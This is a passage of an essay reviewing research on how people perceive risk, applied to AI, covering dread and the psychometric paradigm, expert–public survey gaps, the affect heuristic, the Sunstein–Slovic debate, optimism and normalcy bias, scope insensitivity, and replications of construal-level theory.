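In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their economic benefits. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff et al., 1978) instead asked people directly, having 76 members of the League of Women Voters judge 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, vaccinations and power mowers. They rated risk by giving the least risky item a score of 10 and scoring the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky.

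Participants also rated each hazard on nine scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how quickly it does harm, how new it is, and how well scientists and exposed people understand it. The others covered whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how likely an accident is to be fatal, and whether people can think about it calmly.

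Many of these ratings rise and fall together. For example, scientists usually don't yet understand a new hazard well. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method that finds such patterns and replaces many overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions. Fischhoff and colleagues needed only two. In larger studies, the same group called them *dread*, which combines lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences, and *unknown risk*, which combines novelty, delayed effects and poor understanding. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions, while power mowers scored low. This way of studying risk became known as the *psychometric paradigm*.

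Dread predicted public attitudes better than expected deaths in an ordinary year did. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. In one of the group's studies, experts ranked nuclear power 20th in risk among the 30 items. League members and students ranked it first, even though they thought it killed fewer people in a typical year than anything else on the list. They were worried about a disastrous year, so correcting their beliefs about the usual death toll would not have changed their minds.

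### How much dread explains

Models based on these scales seemed to explain around 80% of the variation in perceived risk. Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, objected that this figure applies only to averages. Researchers had averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard before the analysis, which removed most of the disagreement between people. When Sjöberg used individual answers, the scales explained only about 20–25%.

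Averaging ratings across people can increase the share of variation that dread explains. Suppose 20% of the variation in individual ratings comes from how dreadful a hazard is, 5% from other features that everyone notices, and 75% from differences between individuals. Averaging the answers of 76 people shrinks the individual part from 75 to about 1, so dread explains 20 ÷ (20 + 5 + 1), or about 77%, of the remaining variation.

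The higher figure helps explain why people in general fear nuclear power more than power mowers, but it explains much less about why one person fears AI and another doesn't. Sjöberg thought that people also differ in their general sensitivity to risk. The finding by Rafe and colleagues that people alarmed by AI also worry more about local driving fits this idea. Few hazards are more familiar than traffic, so dread of a strange new technology can't explain both worries.

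In April 2025, 300 Italian workers rated generative AI and six other digital hazards on nine scales like those in the original study. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, found that only AI scored high on both dread and unknown risk. Yet the workers rated AI and internet browsing lowest for overall risk, well below malware and password theft, whereas the psychometric paradigm would predict that AI ranked near the top.

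Still, for each of the seven hazards, workers who dreaded it more also tended to think it riskier, while unknown risk mattered much less. But the questionnaire described AI as a tool for making text, images and videos, with ChatGPT as an example. A worker could think ChatGPT less risky than having bank details stolen and still dread a machine that nobody can switch off.

The two dimensions aren't always stable either. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examines Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and the feeling of dread went together for all four. For two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate, third dimension. If views of AI have a similar structure, a person might resent having AI imposed on them without feeling terror, and a single dread score wouldn't distinguish resentment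 from terror.

### Experts and the public on 71 possible futures

The most detailed comparison of expert and public reactions is *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), which covers 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them from Germany and the Netherlands. Both groups rated 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, judging how likely, risky and beneficial each one was, and how good or bad overall. The table shows some of the average ratings, where positive numbers mean likely or risky and negative numbers mean the opposite.

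| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 70.8 | 55.2 | 61.5 | 45.8 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47.4 | 29.7 | 12.8 | 45.9 |
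| flies airplanes by itself | 44.9 | 25.2 | −13.0 | 37.0 |

The public was much less confident than the experts that AI won't destroy humanity or escape control. If these experts are the standard, the public overestimates both dangers. But the public still thought the destruction of humanity unlikely, and rated it less risky than criminal misuse. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared American voters with AI experts on 18 scenarios and found that voters thought AI dangers more likely than experts did. The gap in concern was especially large for misuse, such as terrorists acquiring AI weapons.

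The German results don't fit the old view that experts judge risks by the number of deaths while the public worries about everything else. Experts saw more risk than the public did in surveillance, in AI dividing society, and in AI coming under the influence of an elite, none of which has an obvious death toll. The public was more worried than the experts about AI in hospitals and cockpits, where mistakes could kill people.

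The two groups agreed more than these examples suggest. Their average likelihood ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across the 71 statements, and their ratings of how good or bad each future would be had a correlation of 0.86. Sjöberg's objection applies here too, because these are correlations between averages. They don't show that a randomly chosen German would agree with a randomly chosen expert.

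The public rated the destruction of humanity about as bad as AI causing personal loneliness (−43.4 and −43.5). The experts rated humanity's destruction less bad than criminal misuse (−80.8 and −92.1). Hardly anyone can believe either comparison on reflection, so the scores are probably quick reactions to 71 statements rather than considered views about which outcomes matter most.

Perceived benefit influenced overall opinion of AI more than perceived risk did among both experts and the public, although risk mattered more to the public than to the experts. If dread dominated people's attitudes, we would expect risk to have the greater influence. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a companion study of the German public, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found weights of 0.710 for perceived benefit and −0.504 for perceived risk. People who dislike AI may therefore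 do so as much because they see little benefit in it as because they fear it.

### When good news makes a technology seem safer

In the German comparison, both groups tended to see less benefit in the futures they thought were riskier. One explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people judge a technology by their general feeling about it, so they think one they like is both useful and safe, and one they dislike is both useless and dangerous.

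Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and two colleagues tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). They gave each student one of four short texts about nuclear power, which described either its benefits or its risks as high or low. The students then judged both. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to think the risks were lower, even though the text contained no information about risk. Those who read that the risks were high tended to think the benefits were lower. The experiment also covered natural gas and food preservatives, with broadly similar results.

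Emir Efendić, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative link between perceived risk and benefit. But telling people that a technology had few benefits didn't make them think it was riskier. If the same is true of AI, a critic who calls chatbots useless won't make them seem riskier, but a company that advertises their usefulness might make them seem safer.

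These results don't prove that people are being irrational, because news about a technology's benefits can justify a lower estimate of its risk, even if feelings play no part. Suppose someone thinks a nuclear plant is equally likely to be well built or badly built. A well-built plant produces more electricity and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident, while a badly built one has a 9 in 1,000 chance. The person therefore estimates the accident risk at 5 in 1,000. If they then read that the plant produces a lot of electricity and become 80% sure that it is well built, their estimate should fall to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9, or 2.6 in 1,000.

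Public opinion of AI could be consistent in the same way. Someone who thinks AI companies are careless may expect them to make worse products and cause more accidents. Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, so this view may be common.

The most extreme danger is different because, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Anyone who accepts this argument should worry more when they see evidence that an AI system can do brilliant research. If they instead feel safer after reading about a new cure discovered by AI, the affect heuristic is a good explanation. Yudkowsky's own early lack of anxiety about AI fits this pattern.

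The affect heuristic can therefore make people too calm as well as too frightened. Half of Americans now use AI to research things, and many of them presumably find it helpful. Liking a chatbot could easily lower their estimate of dangers that have little to do with chatbots.

### Is it irrational to care about dread?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats much dread as a mistake. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that when people have strong feelings about an outcome, they focus on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. For a $20 loss, which arouses little emotion, the median answers were $1 and $18.

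Sunstein's evidence is weaker than it looked in 2002. Many Labs 2 repeated another experiment on emotion and probability from the same paper by Rottenstreich and Hsee and found almost no effect. That experiment offered people money or a kiss from a film star, so the result doesn't refute the finding about shocks, but it makes a general law of probability neglect harder to defend.

Sunstein also questions whether involuntary risks deserve special treatment. People can avoid most hazards if they are willing to pay enough, for example by moving away from a polluted city. He thinks asking how much a hazard costs to avoid is more useful than asking whether exposure is voluntary. He accepts that some deaths may be worse than others and that fairness matters, but he wants regulators to start from the expected number of deaths and to be suspicious of fears that ignore it.

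Slovic replies that counting deaths is not neutral either, because somebody has to decide how to count them. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became safer as measured by deaths per tonne of coal, but more dangerous as measured by deaths per miner. A mine owner and a miner's family could reasonably prefer different measures. In Slovic's view, people have a broader idea of risk than experts do when they ask who controls a hazard, whether those exposed agreed to it, and whether it could kill thousands at once.

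Dan Kahan, another legal scholar, critically reviewed Sunstein's work with Slovic and two colleagues in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They argue that people's fears often express their views of a good society, which vary with their group's values. A government that dismisses such fears as miscalculations may be overruling its citizens' values without admitting it. Sunstein replies in *Misfearing* (2006) that many fears depend on factual beliefs, and that good values don't make a false belief true. If a chemical is harmless, people who demand a ban because they think it causes cancer are mistaken, whatever kind of society they want.

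### Testing both positions on AI

AI in medicine is a fairly easy case for Sunstein. If doctors made 100 fatal mistakes per million treatment decisions and an AI system made 80, banning the system would lead to 20 more deaths per million decisions. Slovic could answer that a patient may prefer a doctor who can explain the decision and take responsibility for it, and that she isn't confused if she accepts a slightly higher risk for this. That is a good defence of her right to refuse the AI, but a weaker defence of a ban, which would also apply to patients who prefer the lower risk.

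Their positions are closer on extinction. Control is more than a matter of taste here, because whether people can correct a system's mistakes affects how many people die, so a proper count of expected deaths must take it into account. Catastrophic potential matters for a similar reason, since a society can recover from many small disasters but not from extinction. Sunstein himself argues in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) for special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm.

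Probability neglect doesn't describe the German public's answers well. If people ignored probability completely, they should have rated the destruction of humanity the highest risk. Instead, they rated it 26 points below misuse by criminals, which they thought much more likely. But the public's estimates of extinction risk change enormously with phrasing, which suggests that many people don't have a clear probability in mind to neglect.

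Sunstein's warning is most useful when people treat dread as evidence. Slovic's defence gives people a reason to count some deaths more heavily, but a hazard doesn't become more likely because it is involuntary or horrifying. Someone who counts each death in a catastrophe as three ordinary deaths could justify three times the precautions. But the concerned group and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project differed by a factor of about 170 over the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. That disagreement makes much more difference than even a generous allowance for dread, and we can't use dread to work out which group is right.

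Better forecasts wouldn't solve the problem of consent. According to Pew Research Center (2025), 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among American adults, only 24% expected to benefit and 43% expected harm, while the rest were unsure. Even if the experts are right that AI will do more good than harm, people who expect others to get the benefits can reasonably object to sharing the danger. They couldn't escape human extinction by moving away, so Sunstein's suggestion that people can usually avoid a hazard by giving something up is little help to them.

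The same argument applies to restrictions on AI. A patient who dies waiting for a medicine that AI could have helped to discover didn't consent to the delay. Slovic and Kahan can explain why a person's objection to an imposed danger deserves respect, but when any policy will impose some danger on people who never agreed to it, somebody still has to compare the size of the dangers.

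## Do optimism, normalcy and scope insensitivity explain calm?

People who think the public is too calm about AI usually blame optimism bias, normalcy bias or scope insensitivity. Optimism and normalcy bias would make a catastrophe seem unlikely, while scope insensitivity would make people care too little about one they thought likely. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking people how likely they think a catastrophe is, but not by asking only how concerned they are.

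*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys that asked people how likely human extinction is within the next 100 years. The median estimate was 5% in two American samples and 15% in a Chinese sample, though the difference was not statistically significant. About three-quarters of each sample put the chance at 1% or more. The surveys asked about extinction from any cause, not just AI.

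These answers imply that people think extinction is possible. The American median of 5% is close to the 6% that subject experts gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, and well above the superforecasters' 1%. But the public's median can change enormously with the wording of the question, so the 5% doesn't prove that people take the danger seriously. In an earlier study that Coleman and colleagues cite, only 3.1% of people gave a time frame of 100 years or less for human extinction. That is compatible with a median of 5%, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% doesn't expect it to happen.

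### Are people optimistic about themselves?

The psychologist Neil Weinstein introduced the comparative method of measuring optimism bias, in which researchers ask people whether they are more or less likely than the average person to suffer some misfortune, such as a heart attack. Some people are at lower risk, so one person's answer is not evidence of bias. But if a group's answers average to "less likely", the group looks too optimistic, because its members can't all be safer than their own average.

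Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed that this reasoning can fail for rare events. *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, a later paper on the same problem, restates their argument that perfectly rational people could produce the pattern. Suppose that 50 people in every 1,000 will get a disease, and that everyone already knows who they are. The average risk is 5%. The 950 healthy people are right to say that their risk is lower than average, by 5 percentage points, and the other 50 are right to say that theirs is higher, by 95 points. These differences cancel out exactly, since 950 × 5 = 50 × 95. But a questionnaire may only let people answer on a short scale, from −3 for "much less likely" to +3 for "much more likely". If the healthy people choose −1 and the others choose +3, the average answer is

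(950 × −1 + 50 × 3) ÷ 1,000 = −0.8.

The group looks optimistic even though nobody in it is wrong. Small samples make this worse. If 5% of people will get the disease, a random sample of 20 has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none of them, and then every member can truthfully claim a below-average risk.

The same arithmetic makes people look pessimistic about rare good events, such as inheriting a fortune, because most people are right to think their chances are below average. If people really preferred cheerful beliefs, they would look optimistic about good and bad events alike. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports five studies that looked for such a preference. In the last two, people estimated the chance of an event with either a bad or a neutral outcome, for themselves or for somebody else. Optimists would have rated the bad outcome as less likely for themselves than for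 the other person, but the participants didn't.

Tali Sharot, a neuroscientist at University College London, and her colleagues defend the existence of optimism bias with a different measure. They ask people to estimate their risk of a misfortune, such as card fraud, then tell them how common it is and ask again. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* cites many experiments in which people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad.

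It is hard to decide what counts as good news. A man might think that 40% of people will suffer card fraud, but put his own risk at 25% because he is careful. If he then learns that the true figure for people in general is 30%, the news is worse than his estimate for himself but better than his estimate for others. If researchers count it as bad news, his refusal to raise his own estimate will look like optimism, even though it is sensible. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, tried different definitions of good news and found that people still updated optimistically about themselves.

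Shah and colleagues later concluded from experiments that optimism bias is unlikely except in special cases, such as sports fans and smokers. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* attributes their results to statistical and methodological mistakes. Burton and colleagues then reported lopsided updating even for neutral events, where people have no good news to prefer, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failure to replicate their result. Optimism bias is therefore less well established than its place in popular lists of biases suggests.

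### Optimism about a shared catastrophe

Garrett and Sharot also asked people to update their estimates of how common misfortunes are in the whole population. Good and bad news again had unequal effects, but people's prior beliefs could account for the difference. So even these defenders of optimism bias found firm evidence of it only in judgments of personal risk, and the chance that AI will kill everyone is more like a population figure.

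Comparative optimism can't apply to extinction, because someone who expects to be alive at the time and gives extinction a 5% chance must give themselves and everyone else the same 5% chance of dying in it. It could apply to smaller catastrophes. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, everyone could imagine being among the survivors. It could also apply to losing a job or falling for a scam. Many more Americans expect AI to reduce jobs than fear for their own, but their answers aren't precise enough to establish a bias.

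People might still be too optimistic about humanity as a whole. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans how optimistic they were in general and how bad human extinction would be. More optimistic people tended to think extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.32). So did people who expected a better future for humanity (0.51), which makes sense because they think extinction would destroy something more valuable. Optimists may also think extinction is less likely, which these questions didn't measure. Optimism could then make people less worried about AI because extinction seems less likely, and more worried because it seems worse. These results don't show which effect is larger.

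### Where normalcy bias and its "80%" come from

The term "normalcy bias" comes from writing about disasters. After two planes collided above a runway in Tenerife in 1977, survivors ran past uninjured people who stayed in their seats while the fire approached, according to io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, an article for general readers. io9 says about 70% of people behave this way in a disaster, but doesn't say which study the figure comes from. Some popular accounts give 80% instead, sometimes citing the same article.

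Both figures probably come from John Leach's 1994 book *Survival Psychology*. Robinson and Higgins (2012), in *When Disaster Strikes*, cite it for dividing people in emergencies into three groups. About 10–25% act promptly and effectively, 65–80% are stunned and indecisive, and 10–15% behave in ways that could make things worse, such as becoming hysterical. The 80% figure is therefore the top of the range for people too dazed to act. Robinson and Higgins separately discuss people who disbelieve a warning, which they call denial. Some disaster researchers also consider both the stunned, helpless survivor and mass panic to be myths. We therefore can't use the 80% figure to estimate how many people dismiss warnings about AI.

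The closest psychological research is on acute stress and comes from the field rather than the laboratory. *Why so many people perish needlessly in emergencies* (Jarrett, 2008) describes work by Leach and Louise Ansell on how the stress of an emergency weakens control over attention. *Why people 'freeze' in an emergency* (Leach, 2004) attributes freezing to limits on how people think under threat. These findings may explain why a passenger doesn't unfasten a seat belt, but not why someone who hears about AI risk on a podcast, and has years to think about it, remains unconvinced.

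A bystander experiment that Yudkowsky describes comes closer to what people usually mean by normalcy bias. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep under the door of a room where people were waiting. When people were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three people waited together, somebody reported it only 38% of the time. If the three had acted independently, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). A person sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time.

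People in this experiment stayed calm despite a visible warning, probably because others were calm rather than because of a long run of uneventful days. For the same thing to happen with AI, people would have to think others are unconcerned, even though most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about the threat to human survival.

Disbelieving a warning can also be reasonable. Robinson and Higgins report that 82% of the people involved in a 1990 chemical fire in Ephrata, Pennsylvania, failed to evacuate, because earlier experience had led workers to think the fire wouldn't reach them. Some were so close that it burned holes in their jackets. Even so, Robinson and Higgins accept that false alarms can "quite rationally" lead people to think they needn't act.

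Suppose 19 of every 20 fire alarms are false. Anyone who hears an alarm should put the chance of a fire at 5%, but should still go outside, since leaving takes a few minutes and staying could be fatal. Similarly, failed predictions of the end of the world may justify some doubt about warnings of AI catastrophe without justifying opposition to precautions that take little money or effort.

Writers on disasters also describe an opposite mistake, *abnormalcy bias*, in which people underestimate how well victims will cope. Someone who thinks the public is too frightened of AI could cite it just as easily as PauseAI cites normalcy bias.

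### Floods that people don't expect

The best evidence that ordinary experience can make people too calm comes from flood plains. Yudkowsky reports that people refuse flood insurance even when it is subsidized to far below the price the risk would justify. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates called people on flood plains "prisoners of their experience", because the floods they had recently been through seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. In 1978 Ian Burton and colleagues reported that dams and levees made floods less frequent but increased the average yearly damage, apparently because people felt safe and took fewer precautions.

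Suppose a river floods every 5 years and does $1 million of damage each time, an average of $200,000 a year. A new levee stops nine out of ten floods, so only one gets through every 50 years. People then build on the protected land, and that one flood does $20 million of damage. The average damage has doubled to $400,000 a year.

Yudkowsky presents this evidence under availability. Later lists of biases about extinction present the same example under normalcy bias, in nearly the same words. Someone who reads both might conclude that two biases make people calm, each with its own evidence, when both labels describe the same observations.

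If availability explains why people fail to prepare for floods, those who vividly remember a severe flood should prepare for the next one, even after decades without one. If people instead expect life to continue as usual, those quiet decades should reassure them however well they remember the flood. The evidence Yudkowsky cites doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also comes from observing people in real places, where other things affect their decisions. Some may have been unable to afford insurance, for example, or have counted on government help.

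Applied to AI, the flood-plain evidence suggests that people who have encountered only minor harms, such as wrong answers and fake pictures, will assume that AI can't do anything much worse. Roy-Stang and Davies similarly suggest that people may expect no major disruption because they haven't experienced one, and that even those who know about the risks may expect bad things to happen only to others. They cite disaster research, but no experiment in which people judged AI.

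Normalcy bias doesn't fit recent opinion polls well. American concern about AI rose between 2021 and 2026, while AI became an ordinary part of life for many people without causing a catastrophe. If uneventful experience reassured people, they should have become calmer. Most Americans also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so they aren't assuming that life will go on as usual. Concern might have risen even faster without normalcy bias, or people may expect great changes at work but dismiss anything more extreme. Supporting either claim requires evidence that normalcy bias is holding down concern about AI, and the disaster research doesn't provide it.

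### What people would pay for birds and lakes

The best-known study of scope insensitivity asked separate groups of people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so the amount per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

Yudkowsky lists similar results. Residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell increased the stated risk about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The amount people would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. At that rate, each tenfold increase in deaths would raise the payment by about 65%. Another study found no effect from a tenfold change in the number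 of lives saved.

Researchers disagree about what such answers mean. Economists use these surveys to put a price on environmental damage, but critics object that an answer can't be a price if it barely changes with the amount of damage. Kahneman and his colleagues think people picture a single exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and their feelings about this image determine what they offer. Others suggest that people are paying for the satisfaction of doing something good, or that they have a rough sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it in answer to any question about it.

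Not all of these explanations imply a failure to grasp large numbers. A woman who can spare $80 a year for wildlife can reasonably offer all of it to save 2,000 birds and have nothing left to add for 200,000. Each group in the bird study also saw only one number. People who would always choose to save 200,000 birds over 2,000 for the same money may still have little idea whether 2,000 is a lot when they see it alone.

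In all of these studies, people said how much they valued an outcome, not how likely they thought it was. Scope insensitivity could therefore explain why someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% treats it as no more urgent than a much smaller danger, but it can't explain why someone thinks an AI catastrophe is improbable.

Scope insensitivity could also make people more alarmed than they should be about small harms. The German public rated human extinction and personal loneliness almost identically, which is an unusually direct sign of scope insensitivity about AI if people meant to compare the two. They could have been too calm about extinction, too upset about loneliness, or both.

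Roy-Stang and Davies argue that scale matters especially for AI because the technology spreads so quickly. They note that ChatGPT had 100 million regular users within two months of its launch, so any harm it did could reach many people. But they also cite research suggesting that scope insensitivity is stronger in decisions that feel close. People may therefore be less scope-insensitive about a catastrophe that feels remote than about today's problems.

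### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Schubert and colleagues tested how people value human survival by describing three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. In a British sample, 83% of those who saw this version ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

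The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original thought experiment, thought the step to extinction was much greater, because survivors of a lesser disaster could rebuild and have descendants. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans agreed with him. Other participants read versions that changed the victims, the harm or the information about the future. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking thought the step to extinction was greater.

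| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Humans become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Humans die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
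| Humans die, but any survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The last column covers only 65 people, whom the researchers recruited through a newsletter and social media groups. All the increases from the first row were statistically significant except those for sterility among Americans and for a wonderful future among people devoted to reducing existential risk.

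The majority's answer in the first version follows from counting deaths, so it is not scope insensitivity. In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths, and extinction adds another 1.6 billion. People who care only about the number of deaths should therefore say that the first step is four times as bad as the second. To agree with Parfit, they must also count people who haven't been born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Schubert and colleagues cite, conservatively estimates that the future could contain 10¹⁶ human lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today. Someone who thinks we owe these possible people nothing disagrees with Bostrom about ethics but may still understand how large the numbers are.

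Schubert and colleagues think many people don't consider the future unless someone mentions it. Two findings support this: their reminder roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit, and agreement was more common among people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. But a reminder to consider long-term consequences also lets participants guess which answer the researchers have in mind, and half of the British participants who read it still disagreed with Parfit. They may have thought about the future and decided that the deaths of living people mattered more.

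Participants also cared about extinction. In the survey of 183 Americans, 78% said it would be bad, and the average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6.0 out of 7. Participants also tended to say that reducing the risk was more important than funding education, health care and social security. In the later experiments, the researchers deliberately left the cause of the catastrophes unspecified, so the results don't show whether people would feel differently about an extinction caused by AI.

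### Does thinking about scale change people's priorities?

People seem calmer about extinction when they have to choose between it and other problems. In one survey by Coleman and colleagues, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. In another, people ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. Polls show a similar contrast for AI. Most Americans worry about it, but few name it as the country's biggest problem.

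Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median American said 30%, six times the median estimate of the actual risk. In a world of 8 billion people, a 30% chance of extinction amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths. If people set the threshold this high because they don't grasp the scale of the disaster, drawing their attention to the scale should lower the threshold and make preventing extinction a higher priority for them.

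In January 2023, the researchers tested whether people take scale into account, using a sample of 1,000 Americans. Half of them first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. Everyone then answered the same question about human extinction. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5% among those who had considered the city first and 20% among the rest, so people apparently hadn't taken scale fully into account. Counting only deaths would have lowered the threshold much further. Someone who chose 50% for the city would then choose 0.006% for the world.

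The lower threshold did not change people's priorities. They rated their preference between reducing extinction risk and addressing five other issues on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favoured work on extinction. The average was 0.64 for people who had considered the city and 0.54 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough that a shift of more than about 0.2 standard deviations is unlikely.

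A second experiment, with 568 Americans, gave some participants a 10–15 minute lesson in multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do. One example was a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands of people. Most got at least two of three practice problems right, and the researchers told them to use the method in the rest of the survey. The lesson, which might have been expected to reduce scope insensitivity, made no difference to their priorities, which averaged −0.69, compared with −0.68 for people who had no lesson. But it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction, which was 5%, compared with 12% for the others.

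Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. However, people who received neither intervention averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, only two months later. That difference is much larger than any that either intervention produced, so something about the samples or the questionnaires probably affected people's answers more than thinking about scale did.

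People may also set priorities for reasons unrelated to scale. Two-thirds of participants in the second experiment agreed that society could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction this century, but Coleman and colleagues point out that someone can believe this and still doubt that anyone knows which actions would work. Others may think we owe more to people who are already ill or poor than to people a future disaster might kill. Someone who thinks this way could fully understand that extinction means 8 billion deaths and still put healthcare first.

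Both experiments mentioned advanced AI only as one example, alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. Coleman and colleagues recommend comparing general questions about extinction with questions about a single cause. For AI, this could show whether people who rank extinction below healthcare do so because of their general priorities or because of their beliefs about AI.

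## Does AI risk feel too distant, or compete with other worries?

Many people who think human extinction matters still rank it below healthcare and poverty. Two ideas from the psychology of climate change might explain why. One is *psychological distance*, how remote an event feels in time, space, likelihood or social terms. The other is the *finite pool of worry*, the hypothesis that worrying more about one risk leaves people less worry for others. In arguments about AI, some campaigners think extinction is too remote to move the public, while some critics think talk of extinction takes concern away from the harm AI already does.

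### Does distance make people calm?

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman built *construal-level theory* on the idea that people think about distant events more abstractly than close ones. For example, you might think about love and celebration a year before a friend's wedding, but about what to wear and how to get there the day before.

Climate researchers used the theory to explain why people who accept that the climate is changing do so little about it. *Climate Change From a Distance* cites several studies in which people who felt that climate change was more distant were less concerned about it. *Cognition in Climate Change*, which cites a climate survey by Spence and colleagues, calls distance one of the main barriers to action. But these correlations don't show whether the sense of distance or the lack of concern comes first, since someone who already doubts that climate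 change is serious will probably also say that its effects are far away.

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed 27 opinion polls from around the world. In most of them, the majority thought climate change was happening now and nearby. In 1997, almost half of Americans already thought it was under way. People who saw it as more distant didn't necessarily do less about it, and in some studies those who thought of victims in faraway places were more willing to support action. The review also found little sign in 30 experiments that making climate change feel closer leads people to do more.

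Cognitive psychologist Ben Newell discusses the review in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). He admits he has often used psychological distance in talks because it starts a conversation. He now worries that repeating the idea could discourage people from acting by making them think everyone else sees climate change as a problem for the future.

However, *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* describes an experiment on 59,440 people in 63 countries that compared 11 ways of changing attitudes to climate change. Making climate change feel closer was the most effective way to strengthen the belief that it threatens society. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the review, because a message can change what people believe without changing what they do.

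According to *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, construal-level theory predicts only that closeness changes how people reach a decision, not that it makes them act. Campaigners who expected more action were therefore adding their own assumption.

### Does construal-level theory replicate?

A more basic problem with the theory is that distance may hardly affect how abstractly people think. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants imagined actions that were near or far in one of the four ways, then chose between an abstract and a concrete description of each. For example, they could describe locking a door as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock". A positive d means people chose more abstract descriptions for distant actions, as the theory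 predicts.

| Kind of distance | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social closeness | new test | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | new test | 0.03 |

The result for social closeness was the opposite of what was predicted, apparently because the abstract descriptions also sounded more positive and people preferred positive descriptions of someone close to them. Adjusting for this brought the effect to almost exactly zero. The effect of time was in the predicted direction but tiny (d = 0.08). An effect of this size means that a random person thinking about the distant future has about a 52% chance of thinking more abstractly than one thinking about the near future. An experiment would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and no earlier experiment was that large.

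A separate project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), repeated 20 studies drawn from the literature, using samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Nineteen failed to replicate.

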